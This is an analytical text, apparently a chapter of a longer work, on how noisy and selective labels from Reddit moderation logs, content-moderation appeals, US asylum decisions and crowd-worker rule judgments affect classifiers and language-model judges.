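Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, looked for the words that lead to removal in each community. They trained models to judge a comment from two separate pieces of it, so that a model could also score a short phrase on its own. The word "mod", short for moderator, scored 0.68 on average and above 0.9 in 12 communities.

To check whether any mention of moderators was enough for a model to predict removal, Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that referred to them without blaming or criticising anybody. Of 60 community models, 16 predicted removal for all 50 comments. The researchers then looked at real comments containing "mod". In 16% of communities, more than 90% of such comments in the study's data had been removed, and the researchers suggest that many communities may have little tolerance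 for any kind of talk about moderators.

That reading is too strong if the rates come from the balanced dataset, as they appear to. Removed comments make up half of that dataset, so a 90% removal rate there corresponds to about 32% on the real site if moderators remove 5% of all comments, and to about 8% if they remove 1%. At either rate, most comments that mentioned moderators would have stayed up, even in these communities.

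There are at least three possible reasons why the models flagged neutral mentions of moderators. Moderators may be quicker to notice comments about themselves, which would fit the high removal rate for abuse of moderators. Some communities may forbid discussion of moderation. Or the comments that mentioned moderators may mostly have been hostile, so that the models came to rely on the word instead of the hostility. The removals would look the same whether a model had learned which comments moderators notice or which ones the community forbids. Asking each community's moderators to rule on the 50 neutral comments would help to distinguish these two explanations.

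For other high-scoring phrases, whether a comment broke the rules depended on information missing from the data. In a community about fantasy football, where people manage imaginary teams of real players, "thinking about starting" and "should I use" strongly predicted removal. The community bans separate threads about a user's own team, but the dataset does not show which thread a comment came from. A model can therefore only guess from the phrase whether the comment was in the wrong place.

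The choice of surviving comments may also add false clues. Kim and colleagues took these comments from October and November 2016, while the removed comments cover a much longer period. A video game discussed mainly in the summer would appear more often among removed comments than among survivors, even if moderators treated it like any other game. Some game titles did get high scores in r/Games. But the researchers read examples and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

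Despite these faults, models trained on removals predicted removals better than prompted language models did. In the next table, F1 is the accuracy measure used earlier for Chinese verdicts, and AUC is the probability that a model ranks a removed comment above a surviving one (0.5 is chance).

| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the community's removals | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| BERT, trained on all communities together | 0.73 | 0.80 |
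| ChatGPT, given the community's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the community's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

BERT, a small language model from 2018, had its largest advantage over ChatGPT in the fantasy football community, where BERT's F1 score was 0.82. ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the community's name and 0.48 when given its rules. On average, however, the written rules did not help ChatGPT, probably because they leave out much of what moderators consider.

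In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from the same removals. They trained a version of Mistral-Nemo, a small open model, on each of seven communities, and each version beat GPT-4o on its own community. The gap ranged from 6 points out of 100 in r/politics and r/science to more than 40 in r/anime. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may be smaller with newer models.

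These tests measure agreement with moderators' removals, not knowledge of the norms. A prompted model that correctly spots a personal attack loses points if no moderator saw it. Based on the Reddit estimates, a perfect detector of the eight norms would flag about 28% of the removed comments in a balanced test and 6% of those left up, for an F1 score of 0.42. Part of the trained models' lead must come from learning local rules, which helps anyone predicting the community's moderation decisions. Another part could come from learning which violations moderators notice, and both raise the test score equally.

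### Which removals users appeal

Appeals may help find wrong labels, because a second reviewer looks at the same post. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users appeal a decision to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Bodies outside the platforms overturn a larger share of the decisions they review.

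| Who reviewed the decision | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeal systems, EU | 165 million over two years | 30% |
| Independent dispute bodies, EU | Over 1,800 disputes, first half of 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 it could review, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
| Oversight Board | Just over 50 in 2023 | About 90% |

Figures from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, show how a procedural rule can distort labels. In 7,378 cases, the platform never sent the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Counting these decisions as moderation errors would raise the platforms' error rate from 59% to 88%. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes the same problem at User Rights, a German body that found 84% of platform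 decisions unjustified overall but 72% when it could review the substance. Two of the article's five writers work for User Rights, and the article presents the figures as evidence of the system's value.

The Oversight Board's 90% figure does not describe Meta's decisions in general either, because the Board selects its cases and prefers those that raise wider issues. As with referrals to the Grand Chamber in Strasbourg, the outcomes of the few cases chosen reveal little about the rest. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Social Media Today gives the 90% figure for 2023, when the Board received almost 400,000 appeals.

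Even a sound reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the post. Meta began letting users add context to some appeals in 2023. In February 2024 it received more than 7 million appeals against removals for hateful conduct, and 80% of those users added an explanation, such as that the post was satire. If the explanation changed the outcome, the second reviewer had facts that the first one lacked. A model that receives only the post lacks them too, so correcting the label teaches it that posts with this wording are acceptable, whoever writes them.

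### From an overturn rate to an error rate

The share of appealed removals that are overturned can be far from the share of all removals that are wrong. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 removals are mistakes, that users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly. Users would then appeal 50 wrong removals and 95 correct ones, and the overturn rate would be about 34%.

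| | Removals | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct | 9,500 | 95 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 145 | 50 |

About 34% of appeals succeed, nearly seven times the true error rate. Yet the appeals barely improve the data, because 450 of the 500 wrongly removed posts keep their "violation" label.

Someone who knew how much likelier people are to appeal a wrong removal could work backwards. With accurate review,

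odds of error among all removals = odds of success among appeals ÷ ratio of the two appeal rates.

In the example, the odds of success are 50 to 95 and the ratio is 10. Dividing the odds by the ratio gives 50 to 950, so 5% of the original decisions were wrong. At the EU's 30% reversal rate, a ratio of 10 would mean that about 4% of the original decisions were wrong, compared with 30% for a ratio of 1 and under 1% for a ratio of 50. The official totals do not include the ratio, so they are compatible with anything from a very accurate system to a very inaccurate one.

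The appeal rate also varies between users. Suppose moderators remove 5,000 posts by professional video makers and 5,000 by teenagers, and 250 of the removals in each group are wrong. If the professionals appeal 20% of these wrongful removals and the teenagers appeal 4%, reviewers will restore 50 posts in the first group and 10 in the second. A model trained on the corrected labels would learn that moderators are five times as likely to be wrong when they remove a professional's post.

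Platforms affect appeal rates by offering alternatives to appealing. Since early 2025, Meta has let people who break a less serious rule for the first time avoid a strike against their account by completing a short educational exercise instead. Nearly 3 million users started one in the first three months for which the Oversight Board has figures, and more than 80% of them finished. Some had presumably broken no rule but found the exercise easier than appealing. Their posts keep the label "violation", just as a settlement can hide the weakness of a lawsuit.

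### Posts wrongly left up

A user whose post is removed usually finds out and has a reason to object. To contest a decision to leave a harmful post up, someone has to see the post, report it, learn that the platform rejected the report and then appeal. Few individuals do all of this. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* covers Tumblr, a blogging site, in the EU during the second half of 2025. Tumblr received 153 appeals presented as challenges to rejected reports. Of these, 144 were invalid, mostly because they did not concern an earlier report, and one succeeded.

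Of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, 39% were about posts left up and 16% were about removed posts, the opposite of the pattern at Tumblr. Among the cases it could review, the centre overturned the platform's decision in 63% of those about posts left up and 52% of those about removals. The difference from Tumblr is largely due to campaign groups, which file disputes in bulk to document hate speech. Three of these groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, filed more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases about posts left up.

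These cases give modellers rare examples of posts that platforms left up but an independent reviewer judged to be violations. But two thirds of the cases concern hate speech, and the groups chose which posts to submit. A model trained on them would learn much more about Slovak-language abuse of Roma people than about Portuguese-language fraud. The Centre's rulings are also not binding, and it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out in the three groups' cases. If the platform's moderators are the classification institution, the platform's refusal to act on a ruling may mean that it still considers the post acceptable.

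Correcting labels only through appeals makes a dataset's labels more lenient. If moderators catch one violation in twenty, the 9,500 correct removals in the example came from 190,000 violations, and the other 180,500 are still online with the label "no violation". Appeals by users whose posts were removed restore 50 acceptable posts but leave those 180,500 labels unchanged. The DSA's public database, where platforms must record their reasons for restricting content, also omits missed violations because it has no entries for unrestricted posts.

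Moderators could avoid both kinds of selection by reviewing a random sample of removed posts, whether or not the user appealed, and a random sample of posts that nobody reported. If 6% of surviving posts are violations, 1,000 random ones will contain about 60. Park and colleagues' two-step search is more efficient, with about 200 violations in 1,000 suspected posts, but it must also include some unsuspected posts at a known rate. Weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection then restores the true mix, as in the random tax audits. The crowd workers who labelled the Reddit comments applied norms shared across the site. Predicting what one community punishes would require labels from its own moderators, with more than one judging each post because they often disagree.

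## Officials who decide like cases differently: Reddit moderators and asylum judges

Most records hold one decision per case, so they cannot show whether a second official would have agreed. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) defines *inconsistency* mathematically as the chance that two officials would decide the same case differently. Fischman gives the example of two judges who each find for the plaintiff half of the time in identical sets of cases. Their records would show the same 50% rate whether they agreed about every case, disagreed about every case, or both tossed coins.

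The direct way to measure inconsistency is to have several officials judge the same cases. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (*Venire*, 2024) knew of only two studies that had done this with Reddit moderators. In one, two moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments, and in the other on 13% of 134. Such disagreements usually go unnoticed. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a large debating community, told the researchers that the rest of the team is very rarely aware of a colleague's decision.

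### Disputes in the moderation logs

Some Reddit communities publish their moderation logs, which list every action on a comment or post, including actions that were later reversed. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) collected 4,272,178 approvals and removals made over five years in 24 of these communities. They study *disputed cases*, in which two or more moderators, human or bot, took opposing actions on the same item.

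Disputed cases account for 578,251 actions, or 13.5% of the total. The paper uses this share of actions to describe about one case in seven as disputed. Each disputed case must have at least two actions, so at most about 289,000 of the 3.7 million items in the logs, or one in 13, can be disputed.

Two other figures seem to conflict. According to the paper, 46% of the actions in disputed cases came from cases involving a bot, and the other 54% from cases involving only humans. But a bot took the first action in more than nine out of ten disputes.

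| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.0% |
| Human | Human | 7.8% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.5% |
| Human | Bot | 0.7% |

If 54% of the actions came from human-only disputes, which are at most 7.8% of all disputes, those disputes would have averaged at least 27 actions each. More likely, 46% is the share of actions that bots took. Based on the table, that share would be 48% if every dispute consisted of one action and one reversal, and a few extra human actions would bring it down to 46%.

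Most disputes therefore involve a human correcting a bot. Those that began and ended with a human make up at most 0.6% of all cases, far below the 13% and 23% in the two audits. Moderators are unlikely to agree that much more often in their daily work than in the audits. A log records a disagreement only if a second moderator reviews something a colleague has already handled, which rarely happens.

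In 93% of the disputes that started with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the item and a human then approved it. Removals that nobody reversed don't count as disputes, so 93% is not the share of automated removals that humans overturn. There were at most about 235,000 of these reversals, compared with 1.9 million bot actions. Removals that stood don't necessarily have human approval, because a human may never have checked them.

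Many of the reversed removals came from crude word filters. One filter for a banned topic caught the word "entrenched" because it contains "tren". In communities about politics, filters for words such as "idiot" removed comments such as one by a user who was "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed these removals, so undisputed labels can also come from crude filters.

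When one human moderator reversed another's action, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days, from 11,587 pairs of opposing actions). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. Newer moderators may also be reluctant to overrule senior ones, which would produce the same gap without any difference in skill. The researchers could find joining dates for only about 60% of the human moderators.

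Disputes were most common over rules that depend on what a user meant. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) also made up larger shares of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Brigading is when users of one community enter another to sway its discussions. Rules about format, such as a minimum length, made up about 11% of undisputed cases, and spam led to few disputes. These figures cover about 594,000 items, the minority that had a usable explanation, after the researchers excluded those where moderators had acted on a whole thread.

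The 24 communities chose to publish their logs, and most are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The rest of Reddit may have fewer disputes, or different ones. The data end on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, because the researchers wanted to exclude any effect of language models on moderation.

### Language models on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues sampled 24,000 cases and asked six language models whether to approve or remove each item. The models received the text and the community's name, description and rules. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the last action in the log. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if approvals and removals were equally common, and slightly less otherwise.

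| Model | Humans only, undisputed | Human reversed a bot | Humans disagreed | Bot involved, undisputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Where humans had disagreed, no model did noticeably better than chance. Where a human had reversed a bot, the models did nearly as well as on undisputed human decisions, presumably because a bot's mistake is often obvious to anyone who reads the comment. They did badly on the undisputed bot cases, perhaps because bots also act on facts the models did not receive, such as account age. Some of the gaps may instead be due to the sample, which has equal numbers of approvals and removals among disputed cases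 as a whole, but not necessarily within each column.

To measure how hard the cases are, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the final decisions. They then calculated how much the text of each item helped it:

log₂ P(final decision | text) − log₂ P(final decision).

A high value means the text makes the decision easy to predict, and a negative value means the text misleads the model. Disputes between humans had lower values than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range. Alipour and colleagues conclude that these disputes are inherently harder and that better models may not help much.

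The conclusion may be right, but this evidence doesn't establish it. The measure depends on what RoBERTa can extract from a single comment, and a stronger model that could read the whole thread might find more. All six language models tested are also well behind the best current ones. Label noise also lowers the scores. If two moderators disagree and the last one to act counts as correct, the label depends partly on who happened to look last, which no model could learn from the text.

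### Judges who receive cases at random

Moderators often choose what to review, so one who removes more comments than a colleague may have picked worse ones. US immigration courts allow a fairer comparison because administrators within each court assign nearly all cases without regard to their merits. Judges in these courts decide, among other things, who qualifies for asylum, which protects people who face persecution in their home countries. They classify claims rather than punish conduct, but as with moderation, each record is one official's yes-or-no decision.

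*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 decisions made by 225 asylum judges from January 2000 to August 2004. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. Each judge in this comparison had at least 50 cases. Even with only 50, a judge whose true grant rate was 50% would grant asylum in between 36% and 64% of cases about 95% of the time, so chance cannot explain the gap.

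Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also looked at asylum officers, who hear many claims before they reach a court. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%, and one officer heard 273 of these applicants and rejected them all. Other offices were much more consistent, so wide differences are not inevitable. The researchers suggest that training and supervision could explain the greater consistency.

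Random assignment makes it possible to put limits on inconsistency even though only one judge decides each case. If two judges grant shares p₁ and p₂ of similar cases, Fischman shows that the share d they would decide differently must satisfy

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ d ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂).

For the two Miami judges, d, the share of claims they would decide differently, is between 83% and 93%. If each claim has one right answer, at least one judge would be wrong whenever they differ, so their average error rate would be at least 41.5%. The grant rates do not show which judge is more accurate. As Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out, the judge who stands out could be the one deciding correctly.

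Two judges who each grant half of their cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the same cases. Similar grant rates are therefore weak evidence that judges agree, but very different rates prove that they disagree.

Recent differences are just as large. In *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), a report by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses US government records, judges' grant rates in San Francisco ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% over the six years to August 2025. These figures combine applicants of different nationalities, and the national grant rate fell during the period, so judges who decided most of their cases in later years would look stricter. Some smaller courts are far more uniform. TRAC reports that the three judges in Omaha all had denial rates between 85.8% and 92.3% from fiscal year 2019 to 2024.

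Asylum judges' grant rates have also changed over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges nationally granted 38.2% of claims in August 2024 and 5.5% in June 2026. The government has replaced much of the bench, and only 43% of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026 had served before President Trump took office. But of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021.

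Judges tend to agree more often when they deny almost every claim. Two judges who each grant 5.5% of claims can differ on at most 11% of cases, whether or not their denials are correct. A model trained on decisions from 2021 would badly overestimate an applicant's chances today, and adding the 2026 decisions without their dates would produce estimates that mix the two periods and are accurate for neither.

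### Random errors

How much inconsistent decisions harm a model depends on the pattern of the errors. As before, let Y be the true classification and Y* the recorded label. Let ρ₁ be the share of true violations that officials label "no violation", and ρ₀ the share of permitted acts that they label "violation". If these two rates are the same for every kind of case, then

P(Y* = 1 | X) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) · P(Y = 1 | X).

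The same formula without X turns the true rate of violations into the rate in the record.

Suppose a forum's moderators rule on each of 1,000 comments, so there is no selection. They miss 30% of violations (ρ₁) and wrongly remove 10% of acceptable comments (ρ₀). The table's last column shows a different pattern of errors, which the next subsection explains.

| Kind of comment | Comments | True violations | Removed, random errors | Removed, errors that vary by kind |
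|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 90 (90%) | 64 (64%) | 45 (45%) |
| Insults | 300 | 90 (30%) | 84 (28%) | 195 (65%) |
| Other | 600 | 30 (5%) | 78 (13%) | 30 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 226 (22.6%) | 270 (27%) |

With random errors, the removal rate of 22.6% is close to the true violation rate of 21%, because wrongful removals and missed violations nearly cancel out. But 79 of the 226 removals were wrong, and moderators missed 63 violations.

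A classifier can survive this, as it could when Reddit moderators missed violations at a constant rate. As long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1, the ranking stays the same and only the cut-off has to move, here to 40% (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5). If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are equal, it stays at 50%. A modeller who knows both rates can also recover the true probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | X) = (P(Y* = 1 | X) − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

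This is the formula that turned malpractice verdicts back into rates of medical error.

Random errors still make learning harder. They shrink the differences between kinds of comment to 60% of their true size, so the model needs roughly 2.8 times as many records (1/0.6²) to learn them equally well. A very flexible model may also memorise individual wrong labels, while one too simple to fit the true pattern may learn a different rule from noisy labels than it would from correct ones. Tests on the record also become misleading. In the example, 14% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would match only 86% of them.

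Using the correction requires measuring both error rates. If two moderators judged every comment independently, they would disagree about 23% of the time, the higher of the two audit results. They would also disagree 23% of the time if both error rates were about 13%. Two votes per comment give only two measurements, the share of votes for removal and the rate of disagreement, but there are three unknowns (ρ₀, ρ₁ and the true rate of violations). A third vote adds another measurement, which is enough to solve for all three if moderators are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. More votes from the same team won't reveal mistakes that the whole team shares, because those mistakes produce no disagreement.

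### Errors that depend on the case or the official

In the last column of the table, the error rates differ between kinds of comment. Many threats are veiled, and moderators recognise only half of the threats that break the rules. A word filter removes every insult that breaks the rules but also half of the harmless ones, such as jokes between friends. Moderators judge all other comments correctly.

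A classifier trained on these labels would score insults (65%) above threats (45%), though the true rates are 30% and 90%. Changing the cut-off cannot reverse that order, and neither can correcting with the average error rates. On average, moderators now miss 21% of violations and wrongly remove 13% of acceptable comments, and putting those rates into the formula gives 79% for insults and 49% for threats. The modeller would need to know the error rates for insults and threats separately.

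Some errors that depend on the case do less damage. Officials probably make more mistakes on close cases than on clear ones. If, for cases with facts X, they are equally likely to err in either direction, with probability ρ(X), then

P(Y* = 1 | X) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(X)) · (P(Y = 1 | X) − ½).

As long as ρ(X) is below one half, both sides have the same sign, so a classifier that outputs only "violation" or "no violation" will still give the right answer. Its probabilities, however, will be too close to 50%. In the forum example, moderators treat threats too leniently and insults too harshly, which breaks the requirement that errors be equally likely in both directions.

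Differences between officials have a milder effect if cases reach them at random. If the two Miami judges had split all the Colombian cases evenly, a model that was not given the judge's identity would learn a grant rate of 46.5%. That rate is a fair forecast until an applicant is assigned a judge, but a very poor one afterwards.

When cases aren't randomly assigned to officials, a model can attribute the effects of an official's habits to the cases themselves. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Chinese applicants won asylum 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% of the time in Orlando. They knew of no reason why Orlando should attract many more genuine refugees, though they could not rule it out. A model given applicants' addresses would rate the claims of Chinese applicants in Atlanta as weak, even if only the judges differed. Similarly, if a forum's strictest moderator worked at night,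 a model could predict that people who post at night break more rules.

### Adding more opinions

The simplest remedy for label noise is to collect several decisions per case and use the majority decision as the label. If each official errs independently with probability e, the majority of three errs with probability e²(3 − 2e). In the forum example with random errors, a majority vote of three moderators would miss 21.6% of violations instead of 30% and wrongly remove 2.8% of acceptable comments instead of 10%. Wrong labels would fall from 142 to about 67. If the third moderator votes only when the first two disagree, the average is 2.23 votes per comment.

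When errors are random, having moderators label twice as many comments once each can be just as useful for training as having them label each comment twice, because the model averages over similar comments. Repeated labels are much harder to replace for measuring error rates or testing a model.

A modeller who has only one decision per case can instead model each official. Koshy and colleagues did this for Venire, a system that helps a moderation team decide which cases need more than one vote. They put a marker for a moderator in front of each comment and trained BERT to predict that moderator's decision. The model can then predict how every member of the team would vote, even on a comment that only one of them has seen. This method needs records that name the official and include enough decisions by each one. It works best when officials handle similar cases, because otherwise the model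 cannot separate a moderator's strictness from the kind of comments that moderator sees.

The predicted votes give an estimate of disagreement. If a share q of the team would remove a comment, two randomly chosen members would differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is highest (50%) when the team is evenly split. An ordinary classifier's probability is a poor substitute because a prediction of 50% can mean either that moderators would split evenly or that they would all agree once they saw a fact missing from the data. Predicting disagreement directly avoids this confusion, and Koshy and colleagues cite a proof that it is more accurate than working from a classifier's output. But it requires training cases with several votes each, which moderation logs rarely contain.

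In a test of the approach under realistic conditions, 34 crowd workers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness. Each of the 3,280 training comments had a single label, as in a real log, while each of the 200 test comments had ten. The model predicted individual workers' decisions correctly 73% of the time. It correctly predicted whether workers would largely agree on a comment 62% of the time, about as often as the workers themselves did. The model's 62% is only slightly better than always predicting agreement, which the published scores imply would have been right about 61% of the time.

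The model was more useful for choosing which decisions to check. In simulations, one worker made an initial decision, and a panel of up to three then voted on selected comments. The best method sent a comment to the panel when the initial decision differed from the majority decision the model predicted. Sending about 60% of comments to a panel this way made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a much larger set of toxicity ratings, with several ratings per comment, just over 30% was enough.

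Sending the most divisive comments to a panel improved consistency much less. If five people would split 3–2 on a comment, one of them chosen at random votes with the majority 60% of the time, and a random panel of three of them reaches the majority's verdict 70% of the time. If they would split 4–1, the figures are 80% and 100%, because a lone dissenter cannot outvote the other two panelists. Panels are therefore best at catching an unusual decision in a fairly clear case. Divisive comments are still worth sending to a panel if the aim is to find where a team disagrees and clarify the rule.

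Six moderators tried Venire on a test queue. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five said the model's predictions influenced whether they did. In earlier interviews, five of eight moderators had worried about the extra work, and four thought people might not use it. The study did not include a live community, so those doubts remain unresolved.

If a team adopted such a system, its log would contain several votes on some cases, which most records lack. But those cases would not be typical, so the team would also have to send a few randomly chosen cases to panels.

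## Labels collected by asking people whether a rule was broken

Researchers can also collect labels without official records by choosing photographs or comments, showing them to paid participants along with a rule, and asking whether each item breaks it. Which items enter the data then doesn't depend on settlements, patrol routes or user reports, and researchers can collect as many labels per item as the budget allows.

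The wording of the question affects the labels. A *normative label* is a direct answer to whether an item breaks the rule. A *factual label* records whether some feature is present, and a computer then works out whether that makes the item a violation. If a school bans fried food, for example, the factual question is whether a photo shows fried food, and the normative question is whether the meal breaks the ban. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people answer the two questions differently.

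### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes, modelled on real ones.

| Code | An item breaks the code if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal, for a school | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
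| Pet, for a block of flats | The dog is large; is not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comment, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive traits; a threat; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited workers in the US and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one group, 20 workers per item answered a yes-or-no question about each of the three features without seeing the code. The researchers counted a "yes" to any of the three as a violation. In the other group, 20 different workers per item read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

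The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap in the share of workers whose answers implied a violation was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Balagopalan and colleagues also report the average gap regardless of direction, about 10 to 20 points, but chance inflates that figure. If a fifth of all people would call an item a violation, two groups of 20 answering the same question would differ by about 10 points on average.

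The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. With 20 workers in each group, only large gaps count as significant, roughly 30 points when opinion is fairly evenly divided, so these shares probably leave out many smaller differences. Among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the factual answers went against the majority, the share was 63%. Comments did not follow this pattern, as the groups differed significantly on 4.9% of uncontentious comments, compared with 3.5% of all comments.

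The researchers picked items that arguably had at least one banned feature, because nobody would disagree about a plain suit. These figures therefore don't show how often the two questions would get different answers about ordinary clothes or meals.

### Why the two questions get different answers

Workers who know the rule also know the setting, which can affect how they judge the facts. An outfit may show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers gave a third group the factual questions plus the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from the normative ones under every code. Mentioning the setting made no significant difference to the factual answers for meals and dogs, but for comments the share of items judged differently rose from about 4% to 10%. Smaller checks found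 no significant difference between giving the verdict before or after marking the features, or between asking about breaking the code and asking about complying with it.

Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If workers wrongly mark each absent feature as present 5% of the time, about 14% of items with no banned feature will be labeled violations, because there are three chances to make the mistake. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since workers who judged violations were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 features. However, they may have marked features to match their verdicts.

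Balagopalan and colleagues' own explanation is that people give whoever they are judging the benefit of the doubt. A wrong factual answer merely misdescribes a picture, while a wrong finding of violation could harm somebody. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability p that a feature is present, that a false accusation costs a, and that missing a violation costs m. The worker should then find a violation only if

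p > a/(a + m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the cut-off is 67%. A worker who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then call it large but not find a violation. This would explain why the gap for meals was widest on contentious items. But the study did not measure how workers weighed the two mistakes, and Balagopalan says in Zewe's *Study* (2023), an MIT News article, that the team did not explicitly test why the gap occurs.

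Another possible reason is that people consider what a rule is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people short stories about rules, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs that was meant to keep out unruly pets. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the wording of this rule but not its purpose, while a customer with a naughty monkey goes against the purpose but not the wording. Both wording and purpose affected how strongly people agreed that somebody "broke the rule". If the rule were applied using only a factual label for "dog", the guide dog would count as a violation and the monkey would not.

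The two explanations call for different corrections. If workers only need more certainty before they find a violation, a modeller can train on factual labels and raise the model's cut-off. If they also consider the rule's purpose, a higher cut-off won't help with cases like the guide dog, which everybody agrees is a dog. Purpose may matter for the comments too, since the groups sometimes differed even where workers largely agreed on the features. Workers might agree that a comment contains a swear word, for example, but disagree about whether a forum should remove it.

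### The classifiers of 2023

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on normative labels for new items. They used ResNet-50 for images and ALBERT, a small language model, for comments. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none.

Switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved ALBERT's accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and the difference was not significant in some tests.

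The comparison with label noise describes the size of the loss, but factual labels err mostly towards "violation" rather than at random. A larger dataset would therefore teach a model the harsher standard more precisely, instead of partly averaging out the errors.

The researchers strongly suspected that training on factual labels was standard practice, though developers disclosed too little to prove it. Their examples included software for checking clothing on building sites and for supervising online exams. They recommended that developers disclose what they asked labellers and at least test on normative labels. According to Zewe, they also wanted to try retraining a factual model on a small number of normative labels, and to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

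### Language models as labellers and judges

Developers now often give a language model the rule and ask for a verdict instead of training a classifier. Some still break the rule into facts first. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) describes a system that splits a ban on images of fatal injuries into separate conditions: a person or animal is visible, the body has bloody injuries, and the injuries seem about to cause death. GPT-4o could get the conditions right even when it misapplied the complete rule. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), a model that reviews how a regulation was split up is told to deduct marks for questions such as "Does this image violate the rule?", which is the kind of question Balagopalan and colleagues recommend.

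Splitting a rule into separate questions doesn't always make verdicts harsher. Under the 2023 codes, any one feature was enough for a violation, so each extra question added another chance of finding a violation. The injury rule requires all of its conditions to be met, so a model that independently misses each of three conditions 10% of the time will catch only about 73% of real violations.

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They had six language models judge 500 exchanges between a user and an AI assistant against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Each model judged every exchange against all 57 rules at once and, in separate calls, against one rule at a time. In one exchange, the assistant told a parent that melatonin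 is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

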